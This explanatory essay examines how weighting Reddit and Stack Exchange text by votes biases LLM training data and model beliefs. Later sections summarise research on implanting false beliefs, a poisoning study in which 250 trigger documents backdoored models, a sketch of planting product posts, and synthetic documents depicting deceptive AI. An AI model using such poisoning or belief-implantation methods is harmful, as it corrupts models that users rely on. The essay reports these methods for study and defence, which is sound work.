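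He and colleagues suggest a simpler method for GitHub, giving more weight to stars from active accounts and from developers who use the software. Either method requires a record of who voted for whom. GitHub publishes one for stars, but Reddit doesn't publish one, and Stack Exchange's data dump leaves out the names behind ordinary upvotes and downvotes. Only Reddit and Stack Exchange could run the calculation on their own votes, though they could pass the results to developers who license their data.

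### Removals

Moderators are better placed than statisticians to recognise a paid post, because they know their forum. Volunteers made more than half of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, The Star reports. A dataset builder who waits a few weeks before copying a forum benefits from this work without having to do it. On GitHub, waiting would have kept out most of the projects that ran fake-star campaigns.

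But the quality of moderation varies between forums. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which Reddit communities with well-established rules did much more to correct misinformation, while some others consistently upvoted unreliable sources. Even on r/changemyview, a large and strict forum, the moderators had no warning of the Zurich experiment, which ran for four months. The agency head who spoke to Bloomberg said that some clients had set up their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. In such a forum, the absence of removals is not evidence that the posts are trustworthy. A builder should therefore treat moderation as evidence only where there is an independent reason to trust the moderators, and should probably exclude small new subreddits devoted to one product.

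To keep a post out of a dataset, moderators also have to remove it before it is copied. The same agency head advised responding to removals by continuing to post, so that new material would replace whatever Reddit took down. A chatbot that searches the live site finds only the posts that are still up, while an archive that saves every post as it appears also keeps those that are later removed.

### A cap on each author

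A builder can limit how much of the corpus comes from one author without knowing who is honest. For Vijeh's brand, 5% of the accounts wrote 31% of the mentions. In a forum with 100 members and 100 mentions of the brand, that would be five members writing about six mentions each. If the builder keeps at most two mentions per person, and nobody else made more than two, those five account for 10 of the remaining 79, or about 13%. It makes no difference whether they were paid or just enthusiastic, since six posts from one person praising a knife aren't needed to show that some people like it.

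The limit works better when applied to each subject than to the whole corpus. A plumber who has written 3,000 different answers about plumbing is the kind of author a corpus builder wants, and an overall limit would discard most of those answers. Someone who recommends the same drain cleaner in 300 threads is easier to catch, because a tool for removing near-copies will find some of the posts. Marketers can avoid any limit by using more accounts, but each new account takes time to build up and gives Reddit another chance to catch them.

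## Whose writing loses weight

Even if a builder could discount every bought vote, weighting by genuine votes would still give some people's writing less weight. People from small groups on a site get few votes because hardly anyone there can judge what they write. People who write in an unfamiliar dialect or an unfashionable style may lose votes for their wording alone, and a classifier trained on popular text can apply the same preference to pages nobody voted on. People with unpopular views get downvotes from readers who disagree, whether the views are true or false.

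One person can have all of these disadvantages, but the remedies differ. Someone who posts in Greek on a mostly English site needs more readers who know Greek, whereas a dissenter who gets more readers may just get more downvotes.

### Voting by agreement

Suppose 70% of voters in a city's subreddit want a new tram line. Two people post equally good comments, one for the line and one against it. Ten people vote on each comment, upvoting if they agree and downvoting if they don't. On average, the comment in favour would get seven upvotes and three downvotes, for a score of +4, and the comment against would score −4, not counting the point each author gets automatically.

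A comment's actual score depends on who happens to vote. With ten votes, a comment needs at least seven upvotes to reach a threshold of 3. Comments in favour reach it 65% of the time, and comments against reach it 1% of the time. If opponents wrote 30% of the comments in the subreddit, they would write less than 1% of those that pass.

Now suppose that a share *g* of voters judge quality instead, and upvote any good comment whatever it argues. If a share *s* of voters agree with the comment, each vote is an upvote with probability

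$$p=g+(1-g)\,s$$

and the expected score from *n* votes is *n*(2*p* − 1). The table shows the results for ten voters.

| Voters who judge quality | Expected score, for / against | Comments for the line that pass | Comments against that pass | Opponents' share of passing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 / −4 | 65.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 25% | +5.5 / −0.5 | 83.1% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| 50% | +7 / +3 | 95.0% | 51.4% | 18.8% |
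| 75% | +8.5 / +6.5 | 99.5% | 91.9% | 28.3% |

Even when half the voters judge quality, a good comment against the tram has only about an even chance of passing. A larger audience helps if more than about 29% of voters judge quality, because the comment's expected score is then positive and grows with every vote. With 100 voters, half of them judging quality, the comment for the tram would average +70 and the one against it +30, and both would nearly always pass. A builder who used the score as the weight would still train on the comment for the tram more than twice as often.

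In the model, the usual defence of votes, that many low-scoring views are hoaxes or abuse and deserve to lose weight, holds only if enough voters check whether comments are true. If half the voters judge quality and also downvote false comments, false comments in favour of the tram pass only 3% of the time, and false comments against it almost never pass. If everyone votes by agreement, false comments in favour pass as often as good ones in favour, and about 60 times as often as good comments against.

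### Who uses the sites

In 2020, 67% of Reddit's American users were male, 92% were under 50, 59% were White and 79% were Democrats, according to survey figures given by Bond and Garrett. About 15% of Americans used the site. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2016, 71% of users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%. These numbers are too old to describe Reddit in 2026, but they come from the years that most Reddit archives cover. They cover all users, and those who vote may be an even more skewed group.

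A site that is 79% Democratic is more one-sided than the tram example, but people sort themselves into subreddits where others agree with them. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (Cirulli, Desiderio and colleagues, 2025) traced this sorting through 120 million comments in 498 political subreddits from 2013 to 2017. Separate Democratic and Conservative clusters became clearer around the 2016 election. People also commented more across group lines, and average scores fell in Democratic, Conservative and since-banned communities.

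Scores would fall this way if users voted by agreement, because they would downvote visitors from the other side. But the figures combine visitors' comments with those of regulars, so they can't show whose scores dropped. The researchers also divided each score by the number of active users in the subreddit, which may lower the average when a subreddit grows.

Only about 5–7% of Stack Overflow users identify as women, a much smaller share than among working programmers. Author reputation depends partly on who feels able to answer. Denae Ford and colleagues interviewed 22 women for a study published in 2016, and the women's reasons for not contributing included doubts about their own expertise and fear of hostile feedback. The small share of women doesn't show that voters mark women's answers down, but weighting by reputation would penalise people who hold back for such reasons even if voters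 treated every answer fairly.

### What moderators remove

A moderator can remove a comment that hundreds of people upvoted. In *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, Huang, Choi and Wan (2024) studied removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users across more than a hundred local subreddits. They found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. The average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62 on a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat (Dataconomy, 2024), so moderators as a group were only slightly to the left of users. Huang says in an interview that biased moderation is "not limited to any one side" (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

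Removals could also look biased because people who disagree with most of a forum get into more arguments and may break its civility rules more often. Researchers can separate opinion from tone better in experiments than in Reddit's records. In one set of experiments reported by Nautilus, participants whose politics were closely bound up with their identity deleted about 13–18% more comments that opposed their views than comments that agreed with them. For other participants, the difference was 0–9%. The strongly committed participants seemed to react mainly to the opinions in the comments, rather than to how offensively they were worded.

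By contrast, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) reports that in a check of 48 removed posts and comments from 24 subreddits, every item had broken a rule of Reddit or of its subreddit. But one researcher judged them all, and the check covered only removals. Moderators who enforce a real rule can still be biased if they overlook the same offence by people they agree with. Detecting that bias would require checking the posts they left up.

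Some of the unequal treatment may also be deserved. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) compares discussions of reliable and unreliable news sites within the same subreddits and finds that moderators were harsher on commenters in discussions of the unreliable sites.

A removal can also change what people write next. Huang's team found that users whose comments moderators had removed became less likely to talk about politics in the same subreddit. A study described by the University of Florida followed about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits and found that after a removal they broke fewer rules and their posts earned more upvotes. The researchers treat the extra upvotes partly as a sign of higher quality. But someone who had learned to keep an unpopular opinion quiet would also get more upvotes, so both studies may have observed the same kind of adaptation.

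In a theoretical model from *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025), even perfectly neutral moderation could silence a minority. When moderators remove abusive posts, each civil post reaches more readers. For example, an opponent of a tram line might enjoy posting enough to tolerate up to 30 more disapproving reactions than approving ones. With 50 readers, 15 approve and 35 disapprove, a difference of 20, so the opponent keeps posting. After the abusive posts are removed, there are 100 readers and the difference is 40, so the opponent stops. A supporter's net approval rises from 20 to 40.

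Bao and Liu have no data on whether this happens. In their model, it requires both a lopsided audience and strong hostility between the sides. Where it does happen, a corpus builder can't correct for it by reweighting, because the missing posts were never written.

### Style, place and occupation

OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3 with a classifier that compared pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt that classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The classifier's score is the estimated probability that a text is high quality.

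Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Each factor had a small effect; doubling local house prices, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point. But the effects add up. A school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000, would average an estimated 13 points more than a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where 15% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. Still, all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

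Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. City schools may therefore score better partly because their students write more about national politics. Using "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points, which puts personal writing at a disadvantage wherever it comes from. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores, so the filter did not favor accuracy.

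Only a third of the classifier's good examples came from Reddit links, so the school results can't show what votes contributed. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this because it tested a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages alone. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the owner's occupation, interests and location, and then scored another page from each site.

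Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages retained 43% of those by game developers and 35% of those by data scientists. Removing only the bottom 10% discarded 31% of pages by home inspectors and 26% of those by realtors. A home inspector may well know more about plumbing than a game developer does. When Wikipedia was the model of good writing, the favoured groups included sopranos and composers, but home inspectors still did badly. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower on all five of the quality filters that compared text with a reference collection.

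Lucy and colleagues found that the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, although they had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found no significant link between a page's score and its country's economic output. Pages from Asia tended to score low, particularly on filters meant to keep only English. One such filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because many of the Eastern Asian pages mixed English with another language.

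Neither study measured dialect directly or tested whether voters penalise it. Gururangan's team does cite research in which filters based on lists of "bad" words disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

Wettig and colleagues later ran their QuRating method on the *AboutMe* pages, sampling 10% of them at a temperature of 2. Weighting by required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by women who described themselves as "mommy". The imbalances were slightly milder than those of the older filters, but became far worse when the team took only the top-rated pages.

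Gentle sampling also reduces the loss when weights are based on votes. In the tram example, the threshold cut opponents from 30% of the comments to under 1%, even though their comments were just as good. Applying the exponential rule to each comment's share of upvotes instead, with a temperature of 0.4, would leave opponents with about 14% of the weight.

### Leaving votes out

Ignoring votes and removals would avoid these biases, but it would bring back abuse along with dissent, and much abuse is aimed at minorities. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023), a study done with the moderators of r/AskHistorians, describes their part in a joint effort to fight racism on Reddit. A forum that tolerates harassment also loses the writing of people who leave because of it.

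Unweighted text also represents people unequally, because those who post more supply more of it. In a forum where 90 members write one post each and ten write 50 each, those ten supply 85% of the posts. Capping the amount of text taken from each author would reduce this imbalance without using votes.

### Comparison within communities, and quotas

Ranking comments only against others in the same subreddit helps groups that are small on the site but have a forum of their own. A conservative comment that would be voted down in r/politics can rank near the top of r/Conservative. The group benefits only if the dataset includes its forum, and a rule like Dolma's, which drops whole subreddits, can exclude it. Neither this ranking nor comparing comments within a single thread helps a dissenter within the forum. Ranking within subreddits also treats the favourite comments of a conspiracy forum as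 equal to those of r/AskHistorians.

Comments from conservative subreddits may not represent how conservatives usually write. Dolan (2025), in *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context*, reports research in which right-leaning users moralised more about politics when surrounded by allies. A corpus that took conservative opinion mainly from conservative subreddits would therefore contain more of this moralising than conservatives' comments elsewhere.

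A quota fixes a group's share of the corpus directly, but it works badly if the builder applies it after the vote threshold. To bring the tram's opponents back up to 30%, training would have to repeat each of their few surviving comments about 61 times, while *Olmo 3* allows at most seven copies. Those comments would also be unusual, since most got through by luck or because the majority liked them. It is better to rank supporters' and opponents' comments separately and keep the same proportion of each.

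Guaranteeing minority opinions a share of the training data requires knowing which side each comment takes. Software can identify languages, regions and subjects fairly well, so quotas for those are practical. Quotas for opinions need another classifier, which makes its own mistakes, and someone has to decide which opinions qualify. Few people would guarantee a share to the belief that the Earth is flat, but a rule that covers only respectable minority opinions won't protect true ones that aren't yet respectable.

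### Scores that reward agreement across camps

Instead of deciding which views to protect, a builder could reward comments that appeal to people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, where users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, which predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

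$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i<sub>u</sub>* measures how generous the rater is, and *i<sub>n</sub>* measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* place the rater and the note on a line between two camps. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so it accounts for approval that comes from agreement. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. X then judges the note by *i<sub>n</sub>*.

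The tram example can be scored by counting an upvote as 1 and a downvote as 0, with a baseline of 0.5. The seven supporters are placed at +1 and the three opponents at −1, and all are assumed to be equally generous. Then *i<sub>n</sub>* is the average of the two camps' upvote rates, minus 0.5, so each camp counts equally whatever its size.

| Comment | Supporters' upvotes | Opponents' upvotes | Score | *i<sub>n</sub>* | *f<sub>n</sub>* |
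|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan for the tram | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | +4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slogan against it | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | −4 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Careful case for it | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Careful case against it | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | +4 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Warning about a fake ticket site | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | +10 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two slogans now have equal scores, and the careful case against the tram scores higher than the careful case for it because it persuaded more people on the other side. In practice the fit also penalises large values, and the penalty on *i<sub>n</sub>* is five times that on the viewpoint factors. The fit therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before it raises a note's helpfulness score. In the original version, a note needed an *i<sub>n</sub>* of at least 0.40 to appear in public.

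Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw notes it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. The 41% is probably too high, because the team used that survey to choose between methods, and the reduction in the next survey was about 26%. Republicans found the chosen notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful.

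*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) proposes using the same approach to find which replies to misinformation are approved of by people with different viewpoints. Like EigenTrust, the approach needs a record of each person's votes, which X publishes but Reddit doesn't. The original version also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings, and most Reddit comments never get that many votes.

The method also gives less weight to some writing on divisive subjects. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, of which X had published 10.85%. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. A corpus weighted this way would have plenty of warnings about fake giveaways but little argument about war. The method also wouldn't favour an accurate comment that one camp rejects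 outright, because the comment would get the same *i<sub>n</sub>* as a slogan.

Modelling viewpoints as a single line between two camps may also be too simple. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note a second viewpoint factor, their predictions of unseen ratings improved by 6%, while a third factor added almost nothing. They interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second factor and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Adding the second factor wouldn't by itself get them published, because their *i<sub>n</sub>* was low with or without it.

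Raters can lose influence too. The original version of the system dropped people whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a check on the notes people had written, this excluded about half of all raters. The rule removes careless raters, but it would also remove someone who is often right when most people are wrong.

When a group is just small, its problem is a shortage of ratings. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. Only Hindi, of the ten language groups they examined, stayed below the overall rate. They recommend recruiting more raters in languages that lack them. A corpus builder can't do that for an old archive, but shrinkage at least keeps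 a lack of votes from counting against a comment.

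## How weighting changes what a model believes

If a vote threshold cuts the share of a forum's comments that oppose a tram line from 30% to under 1%, a model trained on the rest may underestimate the forum's opposition. It may also simply say yes when someone asks whether the city should build the line. Votes on factual questions could similarly lead a model to give a popular mistake as its own answer.

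### What counts as a belief

Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so researchers judge belief by behaviour. On a common working definition, a model believes a claim if it asserts the claim consistently, however the question is worded, and acts on it in related tasks. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition by the philosopher Schwitzgebel that resembles the first half of this one. A model that believes baking soda and vinegar clear drains should also put both on a shopping list for someone with a blocked sink.

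A single question is a poor test of what a model believes, because the answer can depend on the question's form and direction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) studies how models answer when given a passage that contradicts what they learned in training. For one model, changing the form of the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by 95 percentage points. According to *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), models often recognise a fact when it runs from a common name to a rare one but miss the same fact in reverse.

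Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, add two further tests. A belief should survive argument, and the model's internal activity should treat the claim as it treats things it learned in ordinary training. (Scores on a personality questionnaire, such as those that rose after training on viral tweets, don't measure belief in this sense.)

A model can learn that a community approves of a claim without believing the claim. For example, it could predict that a home-repair forum will recommend baking soda and vinegar for a slow drain, but still tell a user to clean the trap under the sink. Researchers can test the two separately by asking the model what clears a slow drain and then what the forum would recommend. But if developers use votes to set the weights and then leave the votes out of the training text, the model sees some answers more often with nothing to indicate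 why, so it has little chance to learn that those answers are merely popular.

### From weight to recall

Although a weight of 2 doubles how often a model meets a claim, the effect on what it remembers is probably modest. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and had a program check whether the references were real and correct. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the average quality of the references followed

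$$q=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The number of works stands in for how often the topic appears in training data, which the team could not count directly. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has separate room for, so the stored facts interfere with one another. A fact's signal is stronger when the fact appears more often in training, and a larger model has less interference. They present this explanation as a motivation for the formula, not a proof.

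Because the fit is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of works adds about the same amount to quality in the middle of the curve. A straight-line version of the fit gives a rise of 0.08 for ten times as many works, or about 0.024 for twice as many. Giving a post a weight of 2 may have a smaller effect, since it repeats the same post without the new wording and facts that a second paper on the topic would bring.

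An average can also hide sudden changes. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model may learn almost nothing from a source until the source's share of the training mix passes a threshold, which depends on the model's size. A weight could therefore have a large effect if it raises a small forum's share past the threshold, but the same weight could have no effect on what the model learns from another source. *LMEnt* (2025) found that, besides frequency, learning may also depend on when in training a fact appears. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with the frequency of the particular name used in the question, as well as with the frequency of the thing it names.

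### When posts disagree

Suppose 100 posts on a forum recommend baking soda and vinegar for a blocked drain, and 40 posts of similar length explain why the mixture doesn't work. The popular posts get a weight of 2 and the corrections get a weight of ½. In training, the model now meets the error 200 times and the correction 20 times. In general, if *n<sub>E</sub>* posts state an error and *n<sub>C</sub>* correct it, with weights *w<sub>E</sub>* and *w<sub>C</sub>*, the odds that a random post on the subject contains the error are

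$$\frac{n_E\,w_E}{n_C\,w_C}$$

so these weights multiply the odds by four, whatever they were at the start.

| Posts with the error | Posts with the correction | Error's share before weighting | Error's share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 71% | 91% |
| 40 | 60 | 40% | 73% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 31% |

If the model follows the frequencies and always gives its most likely answer, the weights don't change its answer in the first row, because the error was already more common. The second row is worse, because the weights turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These weights do the same for any error that makes up between 20% and 50% of the posts before weighting.

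Models roughly follow frequencies when the error is consistent. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions. In the main experiments, the models showed no preference between right solutions and wrong ones that all followed one false rule when the two were equally common. When 60% of the solutions were wrong, the model preferred the wrong one in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. By those figures, a model would prefer the drain error, with 71% of the posts, in most comparisons before weighting and probably in over 90% afterwards.

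Scattered errors did less harm than repeated ones. With four random errors for every right solution, a model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the right solution 20% of the probability, but Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. So 100 posts with 30 different bad ideas about drains do less harm than 100 posts with the same bad idea. Votes tend to favour repeated errors, since a household tip or a popular piece of insecure code spreads as people copy it. However, Krestnikov used tiny models doing sums and makes no claims about commercial ones.

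A model that already answers a question correctly is harder to shift to a wrong answer. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of four Qwen models on statements of well-known facts, such as the capital of France, with some of the facts replaced by plausible errors. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% false they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The answers tended to change suddenly after a long stretch with no apparent effect. Surprisingly, answers about familiar, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. The training text contained only these statements, so the same percentages of false statements in an ordinary corpus would probably have weaker effects.

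In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models contradictory passages to read before answering. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but repeating the information from the less credible source reversed the preference. The passages were in the prompt, and training may have a different effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents and found that naming credible people and institutions in them made little difference to whether the models believed them. If that holds for forum posts, a recognised expert's name on a correction won't make up for giving that correction a low weight.

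### Partisan Reddit text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on forum text and opinions, though it is now old. The researchers further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral text from either Reddit or the news. They then had the models respond to 62 political statements from the political compass test, which places people on a social scale and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

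The models generally moved left or right with the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change highlighted came from left-leaning subreddits, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, from mildly conservative to mildly liberal. Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news text moved it by 0.64. Training on more text and making more passes over it didn't push the model to either extreme.

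The political compass test is an unreliable measure, though. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training often changed a model's score significantly even when the training text had nothing to do with politics. A change in score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model picked up the politics of its training text. The better evidence in Feng's experiment is that scores usually moved toward the politics of the text. The training also affected the practical task of identifying misinformation. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient about misinformation from left-leaning ones, and models trained on right-leaning text did the reverse.

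Feng and colleagues chose whole subreddits by their politics, whereas vote weights change the balance within a forum. A strict threshold can make a forum's text nearly as one-sided as the text they used, as the tram example shows, but in ordinary pretraining that text would be a small part of a large dataset. Their result makes it plausible that vote weights shift a model's opinions, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how far.

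Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, left-leaning documents were 1.77 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with the models' own (*r* = 0.88). But the positions were similar across the pretraining corpora, so comparing the corpora can't show how changing the political balance would affect a model.

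Forum comments may also affect a model's beliefs without stating any. People often upvote reactions such as "Finally, a council that listens", which assumes that the council did something good. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training on such reactions moved six models 14 to 23 percentage points towards the underlying beliefs, on kinds of test item left out of the training. A builder who checks only the factual claims in highly weighted comments could miss this effect.

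### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can give a model a false belief on purpose. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one false claim as true. They then trained the chat model Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 claims.

One false claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. The researchers then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on maintenance, to see whether it would use the false temperature unprompted. The model usually applied plausible falsehoods in such tasks. It also kept them after a four-turn debate with another model and after an instruction to disregard recent training. It gave up absurd ones, such as a new law of gravity, more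 easily. When the researchers merely put a false claim in the prompt, the model went along with it but often gave it up under pressure.

The false belief usually began to show after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The 100 posts about drains might contain 15,000 tokens, and doubling their weight would make them count as 30,000. On these figures, a few upweighted posts won't overturn something a model has learned well, though a misconception that appears in tens of thousands of posts might.

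Two other results are more relevant to weighting, which repeats documents rather than adding new ones. A small set of documents repeated many times taught a model plausible claims about as well as a large set did. Repetition worked less well for an absurd claim, and in one case the rate of false answers fell from 80% to 50%. A model trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as falsely as one trained on varied documents, but it used the false claim much less in related tasks. Vote weights may therefore affect a model's answers about drains more than its use of that information in other tasks.

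Ordinary weighting also differs from these experiments in the text used. The experiments' documents agreed with one another, made up half of the training text and were added after pretraining, with no substantial amount of other text after them. Forum users disagree with one another, and a model also learns from manuals, encyclopaedias and other forums, which can influence its beliefs too.

### A few hundred documents

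An October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute seems to suggest that far less text is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

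This doesn't show that 250 posts can change what a model believes about drains. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other text taught the model to respond to it differently. When other text conflicts with a claim, as it does for ordinary claims, the claim's share of the relevant text matters, as in Krestnikov's experiments.

The result is more relevant to subjects that almost nobody writes about, such as a new brand of supplement. If a company plants 100 posts about its product and votes give them a weight of 2.5, the model trains on planted text 250 times. It's unknown whether 100 posts repeated that way would have the same effect as 250 different ones, since Souly and colleagues counted separate documents. Learning to praise a product also isn't the same as learning to produce gibberish. But a builder could reasonably allow less repetition for claims with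 few independent sources.

### Whether later training corrects the belief

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well, changes how the model talks more reliably than it changes what the model learned in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that models mostly kept their cognitive biases from pretraining when researchers swapped the instruction data used afterwards. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports only modest changes in stereotypes about gender, race and profession across three model families. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that the biases it classes as deep stayed near their pretrained level, while shallow ones increased at each later stage.

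The evidence on politics is conflicting. Ceron and colleagues found that most models matched the political positions in their training data before any post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models were near the centre and their post-trained versions were close to strong Democrats. Both results may be right, because the tests differed and a model that answers survey questions erratically can look moderate on average. The results suggest that a chatbot may not be neutral even if its base model is.

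*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that post-training can leave partisan structure in place beneath balanced answers. When researchers pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction, the base version wrote partisan text and the post-trained version didn't. The internal measure of partisanship shifted equally in both, but the researchers calculated it from the size of their own push, so the shifts had to be equal. The experiment shows that post-training blocked the effect on the text, but it is weaker evidence about whether partisan structure remained inside the model.

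Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, followed a known change to the corpus through both stages. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text, plus synthetic documents about AI systems that made up about 1% of the training data. In some runs the systems in these documents behaved well, and in others they behaved badly, for instance by deceiving people. They then had each model choose what an AI assistant would do in difficult situations.

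Without the extra documents, the model made the bad choice 45% of the time. Adding documents about good behaviour lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. All the models then got identical post-training. When the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without extra documents made the bad choice 34% of the time and the one with documents about good behaviour 9%, but the model with documents about bad behaviour did better than the one without extra documents. Post-training thus preserved the effect of the good examples and reversed the effect of the bad ones, and nobody can yet predict whether it will preserve or reverse a given effect.

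Earlier text can change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models could learn different values from identical alignment training because they had been trained on different documents beforehand.

None of these studies tracks an ordinary factual mistake from a forum. Slocum's results suggest that a developer who knew about the drain error could remove it with a few thousand good documents. But a developer who hadn't noticed the error wouldn't write those documents, and post-training data rarely mentions drains.

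### An experiment nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have trained models on the same forum text with and without vote weights and then measured what they believe. A study could do this by adapting Tice and colleagues' design, using real posts instead of synthetic documents.

To test how weighting changes what a model believes, researchers would need three versions of one forum's text, each with the same number of tokens. The first would sample posts evenly, the second would weight them by votes, and the third would use the same weights but shuffle them among posts of similar length from the same community. The shuffled version matters most because it repeats text as heavily as the weighted version, so any difference between models trained on those two must come from which posts voters favoured. Stack Exchange is the obvious source because it has fuller voting records.

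Before training, the researchers would pick several hundred questions on which posts disagree, and experts who hadn't seen the scores would decide the right answers. The set should include questions where wrong answers score higher than right ones, questions where they score lower, and questions where both sides have similar scores. The model's answers to the last group shouldn't change, and if they do, something other than the votes is causing it.

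For each question *x*, the researchers would measure how strongly a model prefers the error,

$$D=\log P(\text{error}\mid x)-\log P(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

and average it over many wordings. Churina and colleagues use the same measure with the sign reversed. If models simply follow frequencies, then across many questions

$$D_{\text{weighted}}-D_{\text{shuffled}}\approx b\,\log\frac{w_E}{w_C}$$

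with *b* close to 1. For the drain example, the right-hand side would be log 4, or about 1.4. A value of *b* near zero would mean that vote weights hardly affect beliefs, perhaps because the rest of the corpus settles the question. The researchers would also give the models practical tasks that depend on the answer, and ask what the forum would say. A model that predicts the forum better but gives no more wrong answers of its own has learned about the community without adopting its mistakes.

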